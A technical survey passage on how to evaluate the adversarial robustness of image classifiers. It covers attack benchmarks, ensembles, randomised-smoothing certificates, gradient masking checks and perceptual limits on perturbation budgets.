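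Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 models from published papers, none of which had random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 points in 13 cases. For the remaining model, its result was within 0.03 points of that from an attack requiring much more computation. Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and didn't claim it was the strongest possible attack.

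### Measuring how good an attack is

AutoAttack doesn't measure how close its result is to the best attainable one. The true curve is unknown, so evaluators grade attacks against the best curve that known attacks produce together. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, built such a reference by splitting well-known attacks into parts and recombining them into 576 attacks. They ranked each attack by the area between its curve and the lower envelope of all the curves. Which attacks ranked highest depended heavily on the dataset, the norm, and whether the model had been adversarially trained.

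AttackBench applies the same idea to the software that evaluators actually use. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. Each attack had at most 2,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward pass (computing the model's scores) or one backward pass (computing a gradient). For each image, the benchmark takes the smallest distance that any attack found, and these distances form the reference curve. An attack's optimality on a model is then

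(A₀ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (A₀ε₀ − area under the reference curve),

where A₀ is the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the reference curve reaches zero. The product A₀ε₀ is the area that would remain under the curve if the attack never succeeded within ε₀.

For example, suppose clean accuracy is 0.9 and ε₀ is 10, so A₀ε₀ is 9. If the area under the reference curve is 3 and the area under an attack's curve is 4.2, the attack's optimality is (9 − 4.2)/(9 − 3) = 80%. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ scores zero. One that matches the reference everywhere scores 100%, which means only that no attack in the collection did better. AttackBench averages the scores over models.

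No attack reached 100% on average, but some came close. On CIFAR-10, σ-zero scored 98.4% under ℓ0, and the targeted version of Auto-PGD scored 97.6% under ℓ∞. The fast gradient sign method scored 62.9% under ℓ∞. Two DeepFool implementations were among the worst performers under ℓ2, scoring 40.6% and 32.3%, although DeepFool had once been a large improvement.

The results don't show that either way of estimating the curve is better. Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, the top four attacks were all fixed-budget attacks run inside the search over budgets, although in theory a minimum-norm attack should use its queries more efficiently because it doesn't have to start again at each budget.

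Differences between versions of the same attack are more troubling for readers of published curves. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original code for Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, while the version in ART, a widely used software library, scored about 26%. The ART version used five random starts instead of one, so it ran out of queries before trying smaller budgets. On ImageNet under ℓ2, the original code scored 36.2% and another library's version scored 95.9%, and the two used different loss functions by default. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a later summary, advises practitioners to check an implementation carefully before relying on it.

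### Buying a tighter curve with more queries

AttackBench grades attacks one at a time, but its results suggest combining them. Scionis and colleagues (2026) worked out which combination to use for a given number of queries. They started with seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN and a new version of Auto-PGD that, like FMN, adjusts its perturbation budget during the run. They added random restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong classes. Each run could use at most 1,000 queries per image.

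Trying every division of the queries would take too long, so they used a greedy method. Starting with no attacks, they considered every way of giving one run more queries, in units of 100, and picked the one that raised average optimality the most per added query. They repeated this until the queries ran out or no option helped. They chose the allocations using 17 models and then tested them on 13 others. Average optimality on the two groups always differed by less than 0.4 percentage points, so the allocations don't appear to be tailored to the models used to choose them.

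The result is three ensembles per norm, with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble includes the smaller ones, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and extend the same run later. Under ℓ∞, the smallest ensemble uses 800 queries for FMN, 800 for the new Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, and 2,400 for the new Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio, mostly for random restarts.

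Going from 4,000 to 12,000 queries raised average optimality on the 13 test models from 97.8% to 98.9% under ℓ1, from 98.8% to 99.6% under ℓ2, and from 99.3% to 99.6% under ℓ∞. Tripling the queries thus improves optimality only slightly, and least under ℓ∞, the norm for which researchers have refined their attacks the most.

The next table compares the largest ensemble with AutoAttack on the 13 test models. The middle columns show on how many models the ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack. The last column shows the average difference in measured robust accuracy, where lower means a stronger attack.

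| Norm | Over the whole curve | At the customary budget | Robust accuracy at the customary budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Under ℓ2, the ensemble is stronger than AutoAttack, sometimes by a large margin. For one ImageNet model at the customary perturbation budget, AutoAttack measured a robust accuracy of 20.3%, while the ensemble measured 16.8% with 4,000 queries and 15.5% with 12,000. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack is slightly stronger at the customary budget. The ensemble beat it on one of the 13 models and tied on four, and its largest deficit was 0.9 points.

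The comparison over the whole curve needs more caution because it favours the ensembles in two ways. First, the reference curve comes from the same pool of attacks that the ensembles draw on. Second, AutoAttack works at one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines, which overstate the area wherever the real curve lies below them. The difference under ℓ∞ is small enough for this to matter. Averaging their figures for the 13 models gives an optimality of 99.2% for AutoAttack and 99.6% for the ensemble. Under ℓ2 the gap is wider, at 97.1% against 99.6%.

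Query counts are harder to compare. AutoAttack stops attacking an image once it has fooled the model on it, so it uses few queries on weak models and many on strong ones. At the usual ℓ∞ budgets, it used between 192 and 6,691 queries per image on the 13 models. Those queries give one point on the curve, whereas the ensemble's 12,000 give the whole curve. An evaluator who wants only the usual ℓ∞ score has little reason to switch to the ensembles, but they are the better choice for a full curve or a score under ℓ2.

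Scionis and colleagues name three limitations. Optimality is relative to their pool of attacks, so a new attack could lower the reference curve. Building the ensembles required running every attack on the reference models beforehand, and the query totals leave out those runs. Finally, the pool contains only white-box attacks that follow gradients, so it can't fairly test a defence that hides its gradients or has parts without any. AutoAttack's random search partly guards against this problem, as it did with the defence whose claimed figure was 52.4%. The ensembles could include such an attack, since they require only a distance for each image.

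### Certified curves as a lower bound

Certificates provide the lower bound on the true curve, and randomised smoothing is the most common way to get them for large networks. This method turns an existing network into a new, smoothed classifier, which adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the original network on each copy, and returns the class predicted most often.

The guarantee comes from the overlap between noisy copies of nearby images. Let p be the probability that the network gives the winning class to a noisy copy, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. Moving the image a small ℓ2 distance only slightly changes which noisy copies are likely, so p can't fall very fast. As *RRISE* (2026) sets out, if p is above one half, the smoothed classifier's answer can't change within an ℓ2 radius of

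R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Nobody can compute p exactly, so the evaluator estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower bound. The certificate therefore holds with high probability, not with certainty.

For CIFAR-10, for example, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) sets σ to 0.25, uses a first batch of 100 noisy copies to select the class, and estimates p from 10,000 more. The lower bound on p has at most a 0.001 probability of being wrong. If 9,900 of the 10,000 copies get the selected class, the observed share is 0.99, the lower bound is about 0.987, and the certified radius is about 0.55. If the lower bound is below one half, the classifier abstains.

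Each image thus gets one radius, and as *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) notes, these radii give certified accuracy at every budget. The evaluator counts the images that the classifier gets right with a radius at least as large as the budget, as with the distances from a minimum-norm attack. Other kinds of noise give certificates under other norms. For an earlier method on CIFAR-10, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists ℓ1 certified accuracies of 55.7% at a radius of 0.5, 33.2% at 1.0, 17.0% at 2.0 and 6.4% at 3.0. The network in that test was trained on noisy images; with ordinary training, the same method certified only 10.6% at a radius of 0.5, about what guessing among ten classes would achieve.

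The far end of a certified curve can depend more on the sampling than on the model. With σ at 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies of each image, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 0.80, so the curve drops to zero there however robust the classifier is. Ten times as many copies would extend the limit only to about 0.95. More noise extends it further but makes the images harder to classify. Sampling also takes a lot of computation. *RRISE* puts the GPU time for certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with up to 100,000 copies each, at more than 1,500 hours.

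If an evaluator attacks and certifies the same classifier under the same norm, the gap between the two curves at a given budget is the share of images that no attack has broken and no proof has covered. A wide gap could come from a weak attack, a loose proof or both, and the evaluator can't tell which from the width alone. The gap was narrow for one MNIST model at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Croce and Hein measured 93.96% accuracy with AutoAttack, and the proven lower bound was 93.32%, so only 64 of the 10,000 images were undecided. The proof used a method other than smoothing, and the model was trained with certification in mind.

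Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy are much further apart in recent figures for a smoothed model. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares them in four tests of a language model that detects attacks on computer networks. Accuracy under attack ranged from 91.4% to 100% and certified accuracy from 59.4% to 81.7%, with gaps of 17 to 32 points. The paper attributes the gaps to the small sample of 200 noisy copies, which makes the bound on p very conservative.

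Other differences probably matter as much. The figures under attack leave out inputs that the model already got wrong, while the certified figures count those as failures. The attack was a transfer attack built on a substitute model, which is usually weaker than attacking the target directly. The attack budget was also measured in ℓ∞, while the certified radius, though numerically equal, is measured in ℓ2. With 100 input features, a perturbation with an ℓ∞ size of 0.15 can have an ℓ2 size of 1.5, far outside a certified radius of 0.15. The paper presents the comparison only as a consistency check.

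To bracket a smoothed classifier's true curve between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack, an evaluator would have to measure both in the same norm and over all test inputs. The attack would also have to target the smoothed classifier, averaging gradients over many noisy copies of each input. Croce and Hein similarly averaged 20 gradients at each step when attacking models with random components.

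## Using large perturbations to check the attack

At ordinary budgets, an evaluator doesn't know the model's true accuracy under attack and so can't check the attack against it. At very large budgets, accuracy should fall to zero, because no useful classifier can withstand an attacker who may change the whole picture. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to extend the robustness curve until accuracy reaches zero. Evaluators use these large budgets here only to test the attack, and whether a failure at that size counts against the model is a separate question.

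### What any correct curve must do

An attack's success rate must not fall as the budget grows. An attack that succeeds on an image at 4/255 but fails at 8/255 has missed a perturbation that the larger budget also allows.

This check works only if the evaluator runs the attack separately at each budget. An accuracy curve built from sorted minimum distances can never rise, even if the attack is poor. Software can also hide a rise by carrying successes over from smaller budgets. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), an audit of a quantum attention model, carries results over this way but also keeps the separate runs. The attack's loss grew steadily with the budget in 35 of 40 distinct cases, and the reported curve alone would have hidden the five where it did not.

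Accuracy must also fall to the level of guessing. With pixel values from 0 to 1, every pixel is within 0.5 of the midpoint, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that grey image a single label. If the label is "cat", the attack succeeds on every image that doesn't show a cat. On CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, accuracy can therefore be at most 10%. A reader can tell without running the model that a reported accuracy of 30% at that budget must be wrong.

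Carlini and colleagues give a similar bound for MNIST. The median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is below 9. An attacker with a budget of 9 can therefore replace at least half of the digits with real examples of other digits, so no accurate classifier can have a median minimum adversarial distance above 9. Accuracy should usually collapse well before such limits. On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ noise of 0.2 makes most images unrecognisable, although people can often still read MNIST digits at 0.3.

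An unbounded attack must succeed on every image, because it can swap the image for one from another class, unless the model gives the same answer to everything. If it fails on any other model, the attack is faulty. A working unbounded attack always has a 100% success rate, which doesn't measure the model's robustness, so Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the distances the attack needed instead.

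### How masked gradients flatten a curve

A common reason for failing these checks is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients don't lead an attack to perturbations that would fool the model. The two-pixel classifier from the previous section, which is right as long as its score stays above zero, shows how this happens.

Suppose a developer adds a layer that rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to a pixel now usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves from the original image. But darkening both pixels from 0.7 by slightly more than 0.15 makes them round to 0.5, where the score is zero and the answer is wrong. Without the rounding layer, the attacker had to darken them by 0.20.

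| ℓ∞ budget | Best possible attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | model correct | model correct |
| 0.2 | model wrong | model correct |
| 0.5 | model wrong | model correct |
| 1.0 | model wrong | model correct |

The layer has made the model easier to break, yet its measured accuracy curve is flat at 100%. A random start would sometimes land on a wrong answer by luck. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists such lucky successes as another warning sign, along with one-step attacks that beat iterative ones and black-box attacks that beat white-box ones. For a layer like this, the paper proposes backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker applies the rounding when computing the model's answer, but computes the gradient as if the layer left its input unchanged. In the example, PGD then darkens both pixels and succeeds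 within a budget of 0.2.

A saturated output layer can have the same effect. Suppose a two-class network gives a score of 120 to the correct class and 0 to the other. The probability of the other class is then about 10^-52, which is too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer stores the probabilities as exactly 1 and 0. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. Here both differences are zero, so PGD again stays where it is.

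This can happen without any defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained ordinary networks to recognise whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. For two of the networks, the gradient at the first attack step was exactly zero for all 500 filled bubbles tested. The three convolutional networks kept some accuracy even when the attack had no size limit, and for one of them the attack's success didn't rise steadily as the limit increased. Switching the loss function to a two-class version of the difference of logits ratio avoided the problem.

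Gradient masking was once the norm among published defences. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of these completely and one partly. One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers' attack left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 0.031, while an attack using BPDA left 0%.

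In *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy falls as expected when perturbations grow. Under a 40-step PGD attack, it is 44.83% at 8/255, 26.59% at 16/255, 14.66% at 32/255, 8.12% at 64/255, and zero when the perturbation is unbounded.

### A curve that falls too slowly

DRIFT, a defence by Guesmi and Shafique (2025), has a much flatter published curve. It puts four small trainable filters in front of an existing ImageNet classifier and applies one at random each time the classifier runs. Training pushes the filters' gradients in different directions so that an attacker gets no consistent guidance.

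The table gives the accuracy of one DRIFT model, which scores 80.48% on unaltered images. The non-adaptive attacker knows the underlying classifier but not the filters. The adaptive attacker knows both and averages the gradient over 5 or 20 random filter choices at each step.

| ℓ∞ budget | Non-adaptive attack | Adaptive, 5 samples | Adaptive, 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 76.13% | 74.55% | 60.79% |
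| 4/255 | 74.66% | 57.62% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 68.25% | 37.51% | 18.47% |
| 16/255 | 62.96% | not reported | not reported |
| 20/255 | 58.62% | not reported | not reported |

The non-adaptive curve falls by fewer than 18 points while the budget grows tenfold to 20/255, or about 0.08. That is five times the usual ImageNet budget, and a model that still classifies most images correctly there is reason to suspect the attack, even though the curve breaks no strict rule. It never rises, and 0.08 is far below the 0.5 at which any image can become grey. The curve stays high because the attacker computes the perturbations on the classifier without its filters, and so attacks the wrong model. Guesmi and Shafique call these figures an "upper bound" on robustness and direct readers to the adaptive results.

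The adaptive figures are also upper bounds, and probably loose ones at the larger budgets. Going from 10 to 20 samples lowered accuracy by 1.06 points at 1/255 but by 6.34 points at 8/255, so accuracy had not levelled off at the larger budget. DRIFT's main results give 56.74% accuracy for this model at 4/255 using only five samples, about 18 points higher than its accuracy under the attack with 20 samples.

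Guesmi and Shafique also highlight a figure of 64.17%, from an attack that adds BPDA to the averaging. The lower figure is the better estimate because this attack is weaker. The filters are differentiable, so BPDA replaces a usable gradient with an approximation, which may be why the attack is weaker.

They argue that DRIFT doesn't mask gradients, since its gradients have normal sizes, agree with direct measurements of how the loss changes, and come from a smooth loss surface. Those tests are useful but leave room for doubt. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, also put a differentiable filter in front of a fixed classifier and found severe masking. One of their CIFAR-10 models, which chose at random among three such networks, had 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an attack designed for it. Boytsov et al. trained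 their filters very differently from DRIFT's, for at most one epoch with tiny steps, so their result doesn't show that DRIFT has the same flaw, but it is a good reason to attack DRIFT harder.

### What passing the checks leaves open

Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound evaluation. An attack can pass the checks at large perturbation sizes and still miss many adversarial perturbations at the budgets that matter. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* treats passing the checks as proof that its method doesn't mask gradients. Yet at 8/255 the same model's accuracy was 44.83% under PGD and 39.43% under AutoAttack, so the PGD curve was more than five points too high there.

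*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) examines a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the five warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues. On 100 ImageNet classes at 4/255, one version raised accuracy under PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 samples of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.50%, lower than without the defence.

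A successful unbounded attack can be misleading, because a gradient can be good enough to guide a search through large changes but too erratic to find a small one. When its developers tested the Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence, an unbounded attack that started from a blank image and aimed for "cat" produced a picture with cat-like features, which suggested that the gradients were sound. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless found severe gradient masking at 8/255, and lowered the defence's accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

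Attacks can also fail without gradient masking. Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe "gradient traps", in which an attack raises the loss considerably but never changes the model's answer. Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 40% and two wrong classes 30% each after one perturbation. After another, it gives the correct class 45% and one wrong class 50%. The first perturbation has the higher cross-entropy loss, 0.92 against 0.80, so an attack that maximises this loss selects the first, although only the second makes the model wrong.

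None of these checks catches an attack that exceeds the perturbation limit. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' evaluation had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times larger than the limit, because each stage of the attack measured the perturbation from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. A bug like this can push the accuracy curve below the true one while the curve still passes every test at large perturbations. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished images and evaluate them with a separate program, a precaution that any evaluator can copy.

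### Planting an example for the attack to find

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose a test at the budget of interest. They modify the model so that an adversarial example certainly exists, and then see whether the attack finds it. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Generate random perturbed copies of the image, some well inside the budget and some exactly at its limit.
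2. Run all the copies through the defended network up to its last layer.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one, trained to put the original image and the inner copies in one class and the copies at the limit in another. The two groups must be separated perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on this new two-class model, starting from the unaltered image.

Every copy at the limit is now a known adversarial example, so the model's robustness can't explain a failed attack. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They also try about as many random perturbations as the attack makes queries. If these succeed nearly as often as the attack does, the test is too easy to show anything.

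The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 peer-reviewed defences failed the test. In one evaluation, the attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had left part of the network in training mode, so the model's behaviour changed during the attack. Fixing this and increasing the number of attack steps from 20 to 75 raised the test score to 1.0 and cut the defence's robust accuracy from the published 60.15% to about 1%.

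Stronger attacks broke all 13 defences, so every evaluation in the sample was faulty, and the test detected 11 of them. That figure measures how often the test detects a faulty evaluation, not how common faulty evaluations are in published work. The test missed one because the planted examples were too easy; random search found them more than 75% of the time. In the other, the attack itself worked, but the evaluators had set it to move away from the model's prediction instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't reveal that kind of error because the modified model classifies every starting image correctly.

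An attack that fails the test can still be useful. Four of the stronger attacks that broke these defences failed it, which suggests that even better attacks exist. But a low score is a serious problem for an evaluator claiming robustness. When Zhang and colleagues ran a version of the test on the original evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere, the attack found the planted examples only 60% of the time.

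## When a perturbation counts as large

An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 barely affects how an MNIST digit looks, but it is almost half the distance between the two most similar photographs of different German traffic signs. Evaluators therefore need a scale for judging whether a perturbation budget is small or large. Researchers have based such scales on the distances between classes, the perturbation size at which people stop recognising the picture, and formulas meant to imitate human vision.

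### Distances between classes

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) used an early version of the first scale. It computed the average distance from a training point to the opposite class, and called a classifier "not robust" only if the smallest perturbation that changed its output was, on average, far smaller than that distance.

Later work usually reports the smallest distance instead of the average. Risse and colleagues give the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two sampled inputs with different labels as 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for German traffic signs. Two limits follow for any images x and z that belong to different classes and lie a distance D apart:

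- Once ε reaches D, the attacker can turn x into z. A model that is robust on x must then give z the label of x, which is wrong. The model can't be robust on one image and correct on the other.
- Once ε reaches D/2, the attacker can turn either image into the midpoint, (x + z)/2. The model gives the midpoint a single label, which is wrong for at least one of the two starting images. The model can't be robust on both.

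For example, a two-pixel "cat" with values 0.2 and 0.8 and a two-pixel "ship" with values 0.6 and 0.5 are 0.4 apart under ℓ∞. Their midpoint has values 0.4 and 0.65 and is 0.2 from each, so no model can withstand every change of size 0.2 on both pictures.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the same distances with an exact search over whole training sets. Their datasets included SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet classes).

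| Dataset | D, Risse and colleagues | D/2 | D, Yang and colleagues | D/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 112/255 | 0.737 | 94/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 34/255 | 0.212 | 27/255 |
| Restricted ImageNet | – | – | 0.180 | 23/255 |
| SVHN | – | – | 0.094 | 12/255 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 9/255 | – | – |

The full-dataset figures are about a sixth lower for MNIST and a fifth lower for CIFAR-10, as expected, since adding images can only lower a minimum. A budget of 8/255 is 7% of the D/2 limit for MNIST, 23% for CIFAR-10 and 90% for traffic signs, based on the figures of Risse and colleagues.

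MNIST's digits are nearly pure black and white. If they were entirely so, a program could undo any change of less than 0.5 per pixel by rounding each pixel to black or white. Traffic signs are at the other extreme, probably because some of the photographs are very dark. If all the pixel values in two pictures are below 0.07, the pictures differ by less than 0.07 at every pixel, whatever they show.

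Yang and colleagues also prove a converse, that some classifier is fully accurate and robust up to r if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart. This classifier gives each input the class of the nearest unperturbed image. A perturbation smaller than r leaves an image less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, since those started at least 2r away. At exactly r, an input can be equally close to two classes, as the midpoint above is. For a fixed dataset, perfect robust accuracy therefore becomes impossible at exactly D/2.

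The best CIFAR-10 models still fail on about a quarter of the test images at 8/255, which is far below either estimate of D/2, so overlap between the classes doesn't explain the failures. Yang and colleagues attribute them to current training methods. But the classifier in their proof depends on the positions of all images in every class, including the test images, while a trained model is fitted only to the training set. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) adds that even in a dataset with well-separated classes, a sample can lie closer to an image of another class than to images of its own. A model that copied the label of the nearest training image would misclassify such a sample even without an attack.

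### What the smallest distance leaves out

The limit at D/2 concerns one pair of images, and beyond it an attacker can make any model misclassify at least one of the two. Forcing robust accuracy on 10,000 test images down to 90% would require 1,000 separate pairs like this, each no farther apart than twice the perturbation budget. Working out the highest possible robustness curve at large budgets therefore requires the whole distribution of distances, not just D, the smallest.

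A minimum is also very sensitive to bad labels. SVHN contains an image that appears with more than one label, which makes D zero. Yang and colleagues got their figure of 0.094 by removing three of the 73,257 training examples. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 datasets and found nearly identical examples with different labels in five of them. Separating the classes in two of those five required removing 21% and 32% of the examples.

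Even a clean value of D predicts little about trained models. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) rescaled versions of MNIST until the distances between classes matched, and models trained on them still differed in robust accuracy. D isn't a good guide to the training budget either. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) predicted the best training budget from class separation. On CIFAR-10 the best budget was less than a fifth of the predicted value, and on a two-dimensional toy dataset it was about twice the predicted value.

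The distance between classes, D, doesn't account for what a person sees, which is its most serious omission. An image can become unrecognisable long before it resembles a picture from another class. On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ noise of 0.2 makes most images unrecognisable, but it is smaller than both measured values of D.

### Testing people on the attacked images

One remedy is to show people the attacked images and ask what they see. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) asked 349 online participants whether each MNIST sample was a digit and, if so, which one. They still recognised the vast majority of the altered digits.

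In *Accuracy-perturbation Curves for Evaluation of Adversarial Attack and Defence Methods*, Šircelj and Skočaj plotted robustness curves for five classifiers under four attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and used a survey to plot the same kind of curve for people. Their poster reports the result as "Humans win!" but gives no accuracies or number of participants, so it can't be used to choose a perturbation budget.

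Bartoldson and colleagues tested their best CIFAR-10 model with AutoAttack at 8/255, and it failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team then labelled the attacked versions of those images, followed by the clean ones. The published averages imply that they labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, roughly 25% below their accuracy on the clean versions. If they would also have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, which nobody tested, human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

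This is the source of the estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels. The estimate is probably a little high, because people misread some of the clean images too. Bartoldson and colleagues also made a stricter count, with the language model GPT-4 as a fourth labeller. They called an image valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, which suggests that the attack had produced a recognizable picture of something else. The rest showed no clear object.

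A budget of 8/255 is less than a third of even the lower estimate of D/2 for CIFAR-10. Attacks can therefore change an image's true class at sizes where the separation between classes still permits perfect robust accuracy. The classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof would keep the original label on all 727 invalid images, and the usual score would count them all as correct.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports something similar from a lecture, where the audience misread two images attacked at 8/255 in the same way as the model. It argues that such cases may not be failures of robustness. Two images and a short list of possible answers are weak evidence, but the claim is consistent with the larger study.

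### The same size can be harmless or disruptive

The effect on people also depends on which model the attacker used to find the perturbation. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023), 119 online participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. The images were in colour and measured 224 by 224 pixels, and the perturbations had ℓ2 sizes from 0.1 to 50.

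At a size of 30, people's answers depended almost entirely on the origin of the change:

- Random changes of this size leave human recognition intact, by the researchers' estimate.
- Perturbations computed on an ordinary network had very little effect.
- Perturbations computed on a network adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3 moved about 90% of answers away from the original category.

When the attacker aimed for a particular animal, participants chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. The disruption was largely the same at viewing times of up to 0.8 seconds, so the short viewing time doesn't explain the result.

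Spread evenly, a perturbation of ℓ2 size 30 changes each of the 150,528 values in these images by about 20/255. The customary ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is much smaller, at 0.5, but those images have only 3,072 values. A size of 30 is also less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet images, which Gaziv and colleagues put at about 130. People are therefore much easier to mislead than one would expect from the distances between natural images, provided that a suitable model guides the search.

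Weaker forms of this effect were already known. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) found that most participants, given little time, made more errors on adversarial images than on clean ones. They made fewer errors when the same perturbation was flipped before being added, so its pattern mattered as well as its size.

This is a problem for leaderboards. An attack on an ordinary model usually leaves the true class unchanged, so the old label remains valid. An attack on a robust model is more likely to change what people see, and the evaluator then marks the better model down for a reasonable answer. But the effect on people doesn't always grow with the training budget. In Gaziv and colleagues' study, perturbations from a network trained at a budget of 10 disrupted people less than those from the network trained at 3.

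### How recognition fades, and why networks are poor substitutes

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) measured human recognition on CIFAR-10 over a much wider range of sizes. Its attack perturbs an image by at least a chosen ℓ2 size while keeping the model's original answer. Five people gave 260 judgements, with "cannot tell" as an option. For comparison, they also judged images with random Gaussian noise of the same ℓ2 size. A second network, VGG-11, classified both kinds of image.

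| ℓ2 size | People, attack | People, noise | VGG-11, attack | VGG-11, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 85% | 93% | 93% |
| 2.5 | 88% | 81% | 96.5% | 54% |
| 5 | 63% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 8 | 37% | 44% | 64% | 15% |
| 16 | 8% | 5% | 48.5% | 14.5% |

At a perturbation size of 2.5, five times the customary budget, people classified images as accurately as clean ones. Their accuracy fell steeply at larger sizes. At 16, they answered "cannot tell" 83% of the time, and the images had not turned into pictures of another class.

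The 63% figure is based on only 19 judgements, and its 95% confidence interval is 42% to 84%. The attack was also not designed to confuse people, so a search guided by a robust model could probably make CIFAR-10 images unreadable with smaller perturbations.

Borji used VGG-11 as a stand-in for people because a second network is far cheaper than a survey, but the network's results can differ widely from people's. At a perturbation size of 16, the network still recognised almost half of the attacked images, while people recognised hardly any. With noise of size 5, the network did worse than people, recognising a fifth of the images while they recognised half.

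A robust network isn't a safe substitute for human judgment either. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested this with 60 participants and 1,008 images, each generated by a search procedure to make two robust ImageNet models confidently disagree. Participants chose between the two models' answers. On the images where a given model was one of the two, its answers matched individual choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, no better than chance. The majority vote of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

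The search picked images on which at least one model had to be wrong, so these figures exaggerate the usual disagreement. But 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images matched participants' choices only 67.3% of the time on average, while participants matched one another 81.3% of the time.

### Perceptual distances

If norms track human vision poorly, an evaluator could replace them with a measure designed to track it better. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) cites experiments in which people put two altered pictures in different categories even though both were the same ℓ0, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance from the original.

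Two common alternatives are SSIM and LPIPS. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small patches, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares a trained neural network's internal responses to the two images, and equals 0 for identical images.

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measured LPIPS and SSIM for an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 on models that take images and text. The attacked images had an average LPIPS of 0.067 and SSIM of 0.892. For comparison, the researchers also measured two harmless edits. Resaving the image as a high-quality JPEG gave an LPIPS of 0.006, and cropping it by two pixels and resizing it gave 0.074.

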